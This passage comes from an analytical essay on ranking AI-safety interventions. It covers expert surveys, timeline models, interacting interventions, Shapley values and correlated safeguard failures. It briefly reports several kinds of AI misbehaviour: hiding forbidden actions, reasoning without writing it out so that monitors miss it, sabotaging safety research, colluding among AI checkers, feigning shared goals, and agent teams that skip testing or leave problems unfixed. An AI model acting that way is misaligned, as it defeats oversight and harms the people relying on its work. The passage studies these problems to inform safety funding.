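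The surveys agree most clearly on checking AI systems for danger. Schuett's respondents endorsed dangerous-capability tests and outside audits, Uuk's put audits and risk assessments near the top, and O'Brien's favoured evaluations and monitoring. This agreement is weaker support than three independent findings would be, because Uuk and colleagues cite Schuett's work as a source for more than half of their 27 measures, and O'Brien and colleagues modelled their survey partly on it. The rankings also cover only the options each survey listed. Schuett's respondents suggested 50 more practices, as many as were on the original list, and O'Brien's suggested 16 more areas.

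Agreement among experts also doesn't show that they are right, because experts who read the same papers can make the same mistake. Nobody has yet been able to compare these rankings with what the measures achieved. The Delphi researchers note that their panellists are specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

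Some of the conflicts come from what each exercise left out. O'Brien's team excluded governance and Dickens excluded technical research, so their recommendations had little chance of matching. Power concentration is the topic most affected by these gaps. The Delphi panel put it among the five most severe risks, and the summit's leaders wanted much more work on preventing seizures of power. But in O'Brien's survey, the one area devoted to it had too few raters to be ranked.

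Other conflicts are real disagreements. Dickens thinks advocates should stress misalignment, and set aside AI-enabled coups because there seemed to be no way to solve that problem before advanced AI arrives. The summit's leaders leaned the other way on both, but they were divided about misalignment. Those who expected AI to be able to do over 90 percent of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, while those who expected such AI later leaned clearly towards spending less.

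## How does the order depend on when advanced AI arrives?

The summit leaders' views on misalignment varied with when they expected advanced AI to arrive. People who agree about everything else can still rank interventions differently if their timelines differ, because an intervention helps only if it is ready before the danger arrives.

### Effect, lag and arrival

A simple model gives each intervention an effect and a lag, which is the time between funding it and the moment it starts to reduce risk:

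value = effect × probability that advanced AI arrives after the lag

Suppose a fast programme, such as a monitoring tool, removes 10 basis points of risk if AI arrives more than one year from now. A slow programme, such as building a new research field, removes 40 basis points if AI arrives more than six years from now. Half of a panel expects AI early and half expects it late.

| Timelines | Chance of arrival after 1 year | Chance of arrival after 6 years | Fast programme | Slow programme |
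|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.15 | 9 | 6 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.70 | 9.8 | 28 |
| Average of the two | 0.94 | 0.425 | 9.4 | 17 |

Averaging the probabilities favours the slow programme, which half the panel thinks is the wrong choice. The average isn't much of a compromise, because people with late timelines think the slow programme is better by 18 basis points, while people with early timelines think the fast one is better by only 3. The slow programme therefore wins unless early timelines get at least 86 percent of the weight. A funder could instead use a decision rule that doesn't need agreed probabilities, or wait for more evidence, though waiting uses up time that the slow programme needs.

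With these effects, the slow programme is better whenever the chance of arrival after six years is more than a quarter of the chance of arrival after one year. A median forecast doesn't reveal that ratio. Two forecasters could both have a median of four years and a 95 percent chance of arrival after one year, but differ on the chance of arrival after six years, with the first putting it at 10 percent and the second at 40 percent. The slow programme would then be worth 4 basis points to the first and 16 to the second, while the fast programme would be worth 9.5 to both.

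The model also assumes that a programme achieves nothing until its lag is over. Suppose the slow programme could deliver a quarter of its effect after two years, and people with early timelines thought there was a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would arrive later than that. They would then value the programme at 10 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.15, or 11.5 basis points, and both halves of the panel would prefer it. Redesigning a slow programme to produce something useful early can therefore lead people to agree on it even if they still disagree about timelines.

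### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel thinks AI will then equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel's forecast changed mainly because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, where computers can check the results. Patel argues that AI research is similar, because companies can test whether a new training method works without a theory of why it does. Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research depends on such insights much less than mathematics does.

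Other forecasters differ widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate about whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50 percent. The researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20 percent, with a median of 2040 for full automation. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a goal rather than a forecast.

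If full automation is the danger, Erdil's median is enough to favour the slow programme. It implies at least a 50 percent chance that full automation is more than six years away, so the slow programme is worth at least 20 basis points, while the fast one is worth at most 10. Kokotajlo's figure doesn't settle the choice, because we can't tell from it how much of the remaining probability lies beyond 2032. Christiano's figure implies a one-in-three chance that even the fast programme would be too late.

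*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews the methods behind such forecasts. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The latest large survey in the review has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey conducted a year before. That revision is more than twice the slow programme's lag. The median for the full automation of labour is 2116. The wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

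Because the arrival date depends so much on how advanced AI is defined, a funder needs a date for the specific danger an intervention addresses. For example, a defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks has to be ready when AI becomes good at hacking, which may be years before AI can do every job.

Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Too few forecasts about advanced AI can be checked yet to show which forecasters are reliable, so a funder can't weight the panel by track record. The review recommends treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and agreeing in advance on what evidence would require a change of plan. One example is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, which would call for revising the assumptions behind late timelines. Patel cites a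 report from Anthropic that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The two measures may not match exactly, but a funder who adopted that trigger should be preparing for it now.

### Should early arrival get extra weight?

Some people argue that funders should concentrate on early arrival even if it is unlikely, because few people will have worked on safety by then and each contribution will matter more. If advanced AI arrives late, many others will have had time to solve the same problems. The usual reply is that little can be achieved before an early arrival, because legislatures, companies and new researchers all need time.

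Both arguments fit into the model as one number. Let *k* be how many times as valuable a piece of safety work is if AI arrives in one to six years as it is if AI arrives later. The fast programme is then worth:

10 × (*k* × chance of arrival in one to six years + chance of arrival after six years)

The slow programme's value doesn't depend on *k*, because the programme helps only if AI arrives late. With late timelines, the fast programme is worth 10 × (0.28*k* + 0.70), which exceeds the slow programme's 28 once *k* is above 7.5. The threshold falls to about 2.5 with the averaged timelines and to 0.6 with early timelines.

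Suppose an early arrival would leave time for only a tenth as much safety work, and the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total already done. Then *k* is 10, and the fast programme ranks higher even with late timelines. But if companies and governments would also be only a fifth as likely to use the work in time, *k* falls to 2, and the slow programme ranks higher with both the late and the averaged timelines. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the leverage argument can support almost any order.

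Estimates of how fast research reduces the danger are just as rough. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. If it arrived in 2030 instead, the risk would be 42 percent, which supports the view that little can be done in time. McAleese assumed steady progress for simplicity, but noted that diminishing returns would make early research more productive, while a growing field and more relevant AI models to study would make later research more productive.

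In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues for working early, and on risks that might come early, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will probably join later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argues that people working nearer the time of the danger can see better what it requires. He therefore favours leaving narrowly targeted work until later, and starting early on work that sets a field's direction or helps it grow. This advice supports the slow programme if advanced AI is far off, but if it is two years away, it is already time for targeted work.

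### Work to leave for AI systems

AI systems that can do research could shorten the lags. Suppose a safety problem needs six years of human work, and in two years AI becomes able to do that work ten times as fast. A team that starts now will have four years of work left by then, which the AI can finish in about five months. If the team leaves everything to the AI, the work will take about seven months. Two years of human effort would therefore bring the solution forward by less than three months, which matters only if the danger comes very soon after AI can do the research.

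This calculation doesn't apply to work that makes the AI systems doing the research trustworthy. A system with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage the safety research they give it, so people need ways to check its work before relying on it. The calculation also doesn't apply to a treaty that states have to negotiate and ratify, since faster research wouldn't speed up most of that process. If Ord is right about mathematics, it makes more sense to leave well-defined technical problems for AI than to leave it the choice of which problems to solve.

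*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans around uncertain timelines. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safeguards that the company could put in place quickly at any time. They therefore concentrate on methods that fit the way companies already train AI, rather than on methods that could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

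Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence for future work, and expect that AI may take over more safety tasks if progress accelerates. Their plan assumes AI will improve without sudden large jumps, so that researchers can test each safeguard on systems only somewhat weaker than the next ones. If that assumption fails, they may most need the work they have postponed.

### Dividing a laboratory's compute

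A company that builds advanced AI faces the same timing problem when it divides its compute (chips and data centres). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one laboratory that splits growing compute among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project.

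In the model, both running the current AI system and advancing to a stronger one create danger. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later danger by the same proportion. When the laboratory devotes its usual 5 percent of compute to safety research, each month of that research removes 8.3 percent of the danger still to come. Nobody knows the true rate, so Gan chose this one to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments.

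Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly danger and to limit the delay to 12 months, so that a rival doesn't overtake the laboratory. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final system would be about 57 times the cap, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If the laboratory put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator couldn't keep both promises under any policy. Keeping both requires safety research to be at least 0.57 times (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as assumed.

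Productivity thus determines how far safety research lags, much as the time before arrival determines whether a slow programme is worth funding. Gan considers a laboratory that spends a year on safety alone. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan does not establish what is possible between 0.57 and 0.69.

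If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous systems. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a 12-month safety pause works best at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The best time to start the pause moves to the tenth month if stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless. Even then, waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent, so Ord's reason for leaving targeted work until later matters little here.

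*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same basic model to compare taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. The first option reduces customers' services now, while the second makes them wait longer for better AI and for the compute that the laboratory can release once capability research is finished. In the main scenario, taking the compute from customers sacrifices less if they will receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute after that research is finished. If they will receive less, capability research should contribute too.

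Here the unknown productivity of safety research matters much less. Gan compared fixed rules under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where it doesn't also advance capabilities, a regulator choosing a rule without knowing which assumption was true would, with the main budget, end up within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest risk any tested rule could achieve. Lower productivity makes all the rules less effective but hardly changes their order. Knowing whether safety research also speeds up capabilities matters more, and could lower risk by up to 5.9 percentage points when customers can use all the released compute. A funder may therefore be able to rank ways of paying for safety research without knowing its productivity, but can't tell whether the best one makes AI safe enough.

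Both papers describe one laboratory that obeys the rules, and assume the danger ends when the 18-month period does. The 75 percent figure is also much higher than many other estimates. Gan's limits of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same if that figure is lower, but only because the ceiling falls with it.

### Interpretability teams change course

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort over the past year to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team previously focused on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact.

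Lindsey attributes the change mainly to present needs. Researchers can monitor an AI system by reading the reasoning it writes out, but newer systems do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a system's internal activity directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the AI systems were "thinking" at the time.

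In the lag model, these developments raise the effect of the fast programme. The slow programme looks less promising than before, because fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult. Either change can reverse the order, even if the forecast of when advanced AI arrives stays the same. With the late timelines in the example, the fast programme would rank above the slow one if its effect rose from 10 to 20 basis points and the slow programme's fell from 40 to 25. The fast programme would then score 19.6 and the slow one 17.5.

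Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with experiments to measure progress. Two major teams have therefore reduced their work on the long-term goal. If others don't replace them, an additional researcher may contribute more to that goal than before, so a funder who expects advanced AI to arrive late could reasonably support this work.

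## What does a ranking miss when interventions affect one another?

A ranking gives each intervention a single value, but the value of many interventions depends on what else gets funded. Two interventions are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if they are worth less.

Suppose a funder can afford two of three interventions. A law that gives auditors access to AI systems is worth 1 point alone, because hardly anyone is trained to use the access. A scheme to train auditors is also worth 1 point alone, because the auditors would have little to inspect. Together the two are worth 30 points. A monitoring tool is worth 10 points whatever else is funded. A ranking by standalone value puts the tool first, so the funder buys it and one of the others, and gets 11 points instead of 30.

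Now suppose the list contains two filters that block dangerous requests, worth 20 and 18 points on their own. They mostly catch the same requests, so together they are worth only 22 points, not the 38 you get by adding their scores in the table. The better filter and the monitoring tool would have been worth 30 together.

| Pair funded | Value according to the table | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
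| Access law and auditor training | 2 | 30 |
| Monitoring tool and access law | 11 | 11 |
| Both filters | 38 | 22 |
| Better filter and monitoring tool | 30 | 30 |

*Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation* (Dakin and Gray, 2018) explains that substitutes are common in medicine because treatments usually cut a risk by a percentage. Safeguards against the same AI danger may work similarly. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a safeguard that removes 40 percent of it lowers it by 400 basis points, and one that removes 30 percent lowers it by 300. But if both are in place, the weaker one contributes only 180, which is 30 percent of the remaining 600. The overlap is larger still if the safeguards share a weakness.

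Dakin and Gray show how judging interventions separately can mislead a health system. A statin alone costs £13,541 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and a blood pressure drug alone costs £16,119, so a payer with a £20,000 threshold would approve both. But for a patient who already takes the statin, adding the blood pressure drug costs £54,760 per QALY, so the payer should fund only the statin. England's NICE judged the two kinds of drug separately.

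Interactions between interventions change a decision only when they are large enough to change whether an intervention is worth its cost, and most are not. A test that shows which cancer patients will respond to a drug is an extreme case, because it has no value unless those patients then get the drug.

### Choosing one item at a time

In principle, a funder could avoid these mistakes by valuing every combination of proposals. But the 208 proposals in the Peregrine report make 21,528 pairs, about 1.5 million sets of three, and more than 33 quadrillion sets of ten.

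A much quicker method, which computer scientists call greedy, is to choose the best proposal, re-estimate the others given that choice, add whichever now contributes most, and repeat. Choosing ten proposals this way takes 2,035 estimates. In the filter example, the funder buys the better filter and then the monitoring tool, because the other filter would now add only 2 points.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved a limit on how far the greedy method can fall short. Their theorem applies when the funder can choose a fixed number of items and the values are submodular, meaning that what an item adds can shrink but never grow as more of the others are chosen. The greedy choice is worth at least 1 − ((*K* − 1)/*K*)^*K* of the best possible choice, where *K* is the number of items. That is 75 percent for two items, 65 percent for ten and never less than 63 percent.

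Suppose there are four routes to a disaster, closing each is worth 5 points, and a funder can afford two interventions. One intervention closes routes 1 and 2, another closes routes 3 and 4, and a third closes routes 2 and 3 and has a tiny extra benefit. A greedy funder starts with the third because it is worth slightly more than either of the others. Each of the others would then add only 5 points, because one of its routes is already closed. The total is about 15, although the first two together would have been worth 20.

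The theorem also assumes that the funder knows exactly what each item adds and that adding an item never makes the total worse. Rough estimates weaken the guarantee, and it can fail if some interventions might backfire.

### Why complements are harder

The guarantee does not hold at all when interventions are complements. In the auditing example, the greedy funder buys the monitoring tool first. The law and the training scheme would then each add only 1 point, so the funder ends up with 11 out of a possible 30. Even if the law and the scheme were worth 3,000 together, the funder would still choose the tool.

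*Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (Feldman and Izsak, 2014) describes a case that no practical method can solve. Applied to 20 proposals and a budget for ten, only one set of ten would work, and every other set of ten or fewer would achieve nothing. Testing smaller sets would not help identify which of the 184,756 possible sets of ten is the right one.

Real lists are unlikely to be that bad, and Feldman and Izsak offer a method for milder cases. It is still greedy, but it considers an item together with its complements, so it would find the law and the training scheme. The guarantee depends on *d*, the largest number of other items that can raise the value of any one item:

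guaranteed share of the best choice = 1 − e^(−1/(*d* + 1))

The method's worst case is the familiar 63 percent when there are no complements. It falls to 39 percent if each item has at most one complement, 28 percent with two and 15 percent with five. The method will often do better, but the funder has to know which items complement which, and a ranking doesn't contain that information.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

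Finding software flaws and fixing them are strong complements, since a flaw that nobody fixes leaves the software as vulnerable as before. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets security researchers use its most capable models to find and repair flaws. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, the project had 37,966 findings by November 2, and Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger.

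*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports 5,276 separate flaws, excluding the many duplicates on the list and the findings Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers. Between early September and early November, the number of findings grew by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15.

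Checking the findings is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic therefore began offering free scans to maintainers who want them. Those maintainers check the results themselves, which can take time they need for repairs. By November, the maintainers of cURL, a data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and classing the other six as low severity.

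The ledger understates the project's usefulness. It covers only open-source software, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own products. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Some fixes take months, so recent findings may still lead to more.

Even so, the case shows how a ranking can go out of date when one of two complementary interventions becomes much easier. A funder might once have ranked finding flaws above paying people to fix them. With thousands of reports waiting, another thousand adds little, so the funder may now do much more good by paying for an extra maintainer.

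AI could eventually make repairs easy too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws. The models rarely blocked every known line of attack without also changing how the program behaved. More capable models have come out since, but in that test the ability to repair flaws lagged well behind the ability to find them.

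### More agents, less checking

Adding workers can also lead each one to check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within budget.

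With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the study's five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. They were also less likely to fix problems they noticed, because those problems lay outside their own part of the work. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting repairs accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. However, the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so they can't be sure the behaviours caused the gap. The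 link was much weaker on the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A table that credited each extra reviewer with a fixed safety gain would have been wrong. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, as did having the manager write a document that set out the safety requirements. The study tested these two measures separately and together, so we can see how they interact.

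| Gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points | Safety lead | Safety document | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis task | 26.4 | 15.2 | 41.6 | 31.8 |
| News task | 1.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task the measures were substitutes, partly because no program can catch more than 100 percent of cases. With Mythos Preview, the lead added 79 points and the document added 54, but together they could not add 133. On the news task the measures look like weak complements, though a difference of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance.

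The best single measure was the lead on one task and the document on the other, but the combination did best on both. A company that has to choose measures before it knows what its agents will be doing would therefore learn more from testing the combination than from ranking the measures individually. All five models were from the Claude family, so the result may not hold for other models.

### Ranking packages

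Health economists deal with interactions by ranking packages of treatments. Dakin and Gray recommend comparing every combination of interacting treatments as a separate option. For a statin and a blood pressure drug, the options are neither drug, either one alone, or both. The number of packages to compare doubles with each added intervention, so five interventions make 32 packages and ten make 1,024.

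WHO-CHOICE avoids most of this work by adding the next most cost-effective intervention at each step (Bertram, Lauer and colleagues, 2021, *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting*). This greedy method handles substitutes well but can miss a pair of interventions that are valuable only together, unless someone has already listed the pair as one intervention.

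WHO-CHOICE also assumes that a health system can deliver whatever the analysts propose. This prevents a good treatment from ranking low just because clinics are badly run. For software flaws, the same assumption would hide the shortage of people to check and repair them, which is what a funder most needs to know.

Good evidence on packages is hard to get. Dakin and Gray consider the best source to be factorial trials, which randomly assign people to one treatment, the other, both or neither, much as Srinivasan and colleagues did with AI teams. Researchers can run such trials on safeguards inside a company, but not on treaties or national laws. Where trials are missing, WHO-CHOICE usually assumes that each treatment removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk. That may be reasonable for two filters, but it treats every pair as substitutes, so it would be badly wrong for complements such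 as auditors and access. The survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* asked experts which measures they would combine, but not how much more the combination would achieve.

Dakin and Gray suggest some ways to reduce the work. If an intervention is clearly worth funding whatever else happens, a payer can approve it first and then judge the others on the assumption that it is in place. A payer can also start with the last step in a sequence, for example by choosing the best cancer treatment before deciding how much to spend on screening. Similarly, an AI company could first decide what to do if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, since the test is of little use if its result changes nothing.

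### Mapping what depends on what

A funder who can't value every package can still ask which interventions make others possible. Feldman and Izsak's method needs this information, and experts can often supply it without estimating any numbers. For example, they may know that auditors need access without knowing how much risk an auditing law would remove.

An expert who spent one minute on each of the 21,528 pairs in the Peregrine report would need about nine working weeks. Comparing proposals only within the same domain would reduce this to 2,600 pairs, or about 43 hours, if the eight domains were equal in size. This shortcut resembles a rule of thumb in health economics that large interactions mostly occur between treatments given to the same patients. For AI, it could miss some of the most important links, such as when states will sign a treaty only if engineers develop a way to verify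 it. Comparing proposals in pairs can also miss interactions among three or more, such as when a law achieves nothing without both a competent regulator and access for its inspectors.

### Credit and the next dollar

The auditing example also shows how Shapley values divide the credit for a shared result, by averaging what each intervention adds over every order in which the interventions could join. Suppose funders pay for all three interventions, which together produce 40 points. The law adds 29 points in the half of the orders where it joins after the training scheme, and 1 point in the half where it joins before. Its Shapley value is therefore 15, and so is the scheme's. The monitoring tool adds 10 points in every order, so its Shapley value is 10.

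Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that people who cooperate should try to maximize their Shapley values instead of the difference that each of them makes alone. Suppose 20 people can either work on one project worth 100 points that needs all of them, or each complete a separate project worth 10. The joint project fails if anyone leaves, so each person seems to make a difference of 100 points by staying. Their Shapley values divide the 100 points equally, giving each person only 5. Maximizing Shapley values therefore leads them to the better choice, the separate projects, which produce 200 points in total.

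The values depend on how the analyst counts participants. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30 percent of its 10 million people, and a charity raises this to 35 percent by spending $100,000 on reminders. If the analyst counts the government as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the analyst counts it as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, at $2.20 each. Exact values also take a lot of computation when there are many participants, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added participant.

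A more basic objection is that credit for a shared result doesn't show where the next dollar should go. A commenter on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post that defends Shapley values, points out that these values give the wrong answer when other people's decisions are already fixed. Toby Ord similarly would use them only while those decisions are still "live".

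Even then, Shapley values can mislead. The commenter imagines three teams that could each try to develop a vaccine, at a cost of 2 and with a 50 percent chance of success. One success is worth 8, and further successes add nothing. Each team's Shapley value is positive, at one third, so all three might go ahead. Their combined expected gain after costs would be 1, but it would be 2 if one team stayed out. Another commenter replied that the teams should also compare their Shapley values with what else they could do with the money. But teams that share a goal and can talk to one another can instead agree on who should try.

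The auditing example has the same problem. The access law has a Shapley value of 15 and the monitoring tool has 10, so a funder who ranks by Shapley value and can afford two items would correctly choose the law and the training scheme. But if the funder can afford only one and nobody else will pay for the training, the law adds 1 point and the tool adds 10.

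## What if several safeguards fail for the same reason?

Two filters that catch the same requests are worth less together than their separate scores suggest. The loss can be much larger when a single condition disables a whole set of safeguards. A ranking that scores each safeguard on its own can't account for these losses.

### Layered protection

Engineers who can't build one perfect safeguard often use several, so that each can catch what the others miss. Nuclear plants combine reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. Some AI companies now describe their safety plans in similar terms, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026).

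Dung and Mai show how much depends on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose any one of ten safeguards would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases (0.1 to the tenth power). If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of them add no protection. A single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time would fail far more often than the ten independent ones together, but only a tenth as often as the ten correlated ones.

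### The beta-factor model

Real safeguards usually lie between these extremes. Nuclear engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for an event that disables several layers at once, such as a flood that reaches every backup generator. The simplest way to include such events in a calculation is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause that disables all the layers. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *Q*, then:

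probability that all fail ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)^*n*

Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that makes all three fail. The shared cause then occurs 1 percent of the time, and each layer fails for its own reasons 9 percent of the time. All three fail together with a probability of 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07 percent, which is about eleven times the 0.1 percent for fully independent layers.

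Suppose a funder can add a fourth layer. One candidate fails 10 percent of the time but has the same weakness as the first three. The other fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons.

| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Three layers | Add a reliable layer with the same weakness | Add an unrelated layer that fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
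| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% | 0.54% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% | 2.51% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

When β is 10 percent, the unreliable candidate lowers the chance of joint failure by about eight times as much as the reliable one, even though a ranking by reliability would put the reliable one far ahead. The unreliable candidate would still be the better choice if it failed 93 percent of the time. The reliable candidate is better only when β is below about 0.8 percent, so a funder who chooses it is assuming that the layers are almost completely independent.

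Adding more layers of the same kind can't solve the problem, because the chance that all the layers fail together never falls below the 1 percent chance of the shared cause. Ten layers with a β of 10 percent are therefore no better than a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every layer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for US nuclear plants now mostly use the more detailed alpha factor and multiple Greek letter models. These allow a cause to disable some layers and spare others. In the three-layer example, if half of each layer's shared failures affect only one of the other two layers, the chance that all three fail drops from 1.07 to about 0.64 percent, still more than six times the figure for independent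 layers.

Nuclear analysts can estimate these shares from records of equipment failures. Nobody has such records for safeguards against an AI catastrophe, so researchers have to reason about which safeguards might fail together, or measure shared errors in simpler settings.

### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai took the first approach for seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave as their developers intend:

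- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):* people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):* an AI system gives some or all of the ratings, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalization:* a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may end up performing better than the supervisor.
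- *Debate:* two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- *Representation engineering:* researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
- *Scientist AI:* a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals.
- *Iterated amplification:* a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined results, and the process repeats.

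They then considered seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety:

- *Safety tax:* developers are unwilling or unable to accept what the technique costs them, usually in performance.
- *Capability:* AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Deception:* AI systems learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
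- *Collusion:* AI systems that are supposed to check one another work together against people.
- *Emergent misalignment:* narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- *Evaluation:* judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- *Generalization:* what a system learns in safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

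In the table, ✗ means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable, – that they don't, and ? that they find it unclear.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
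| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
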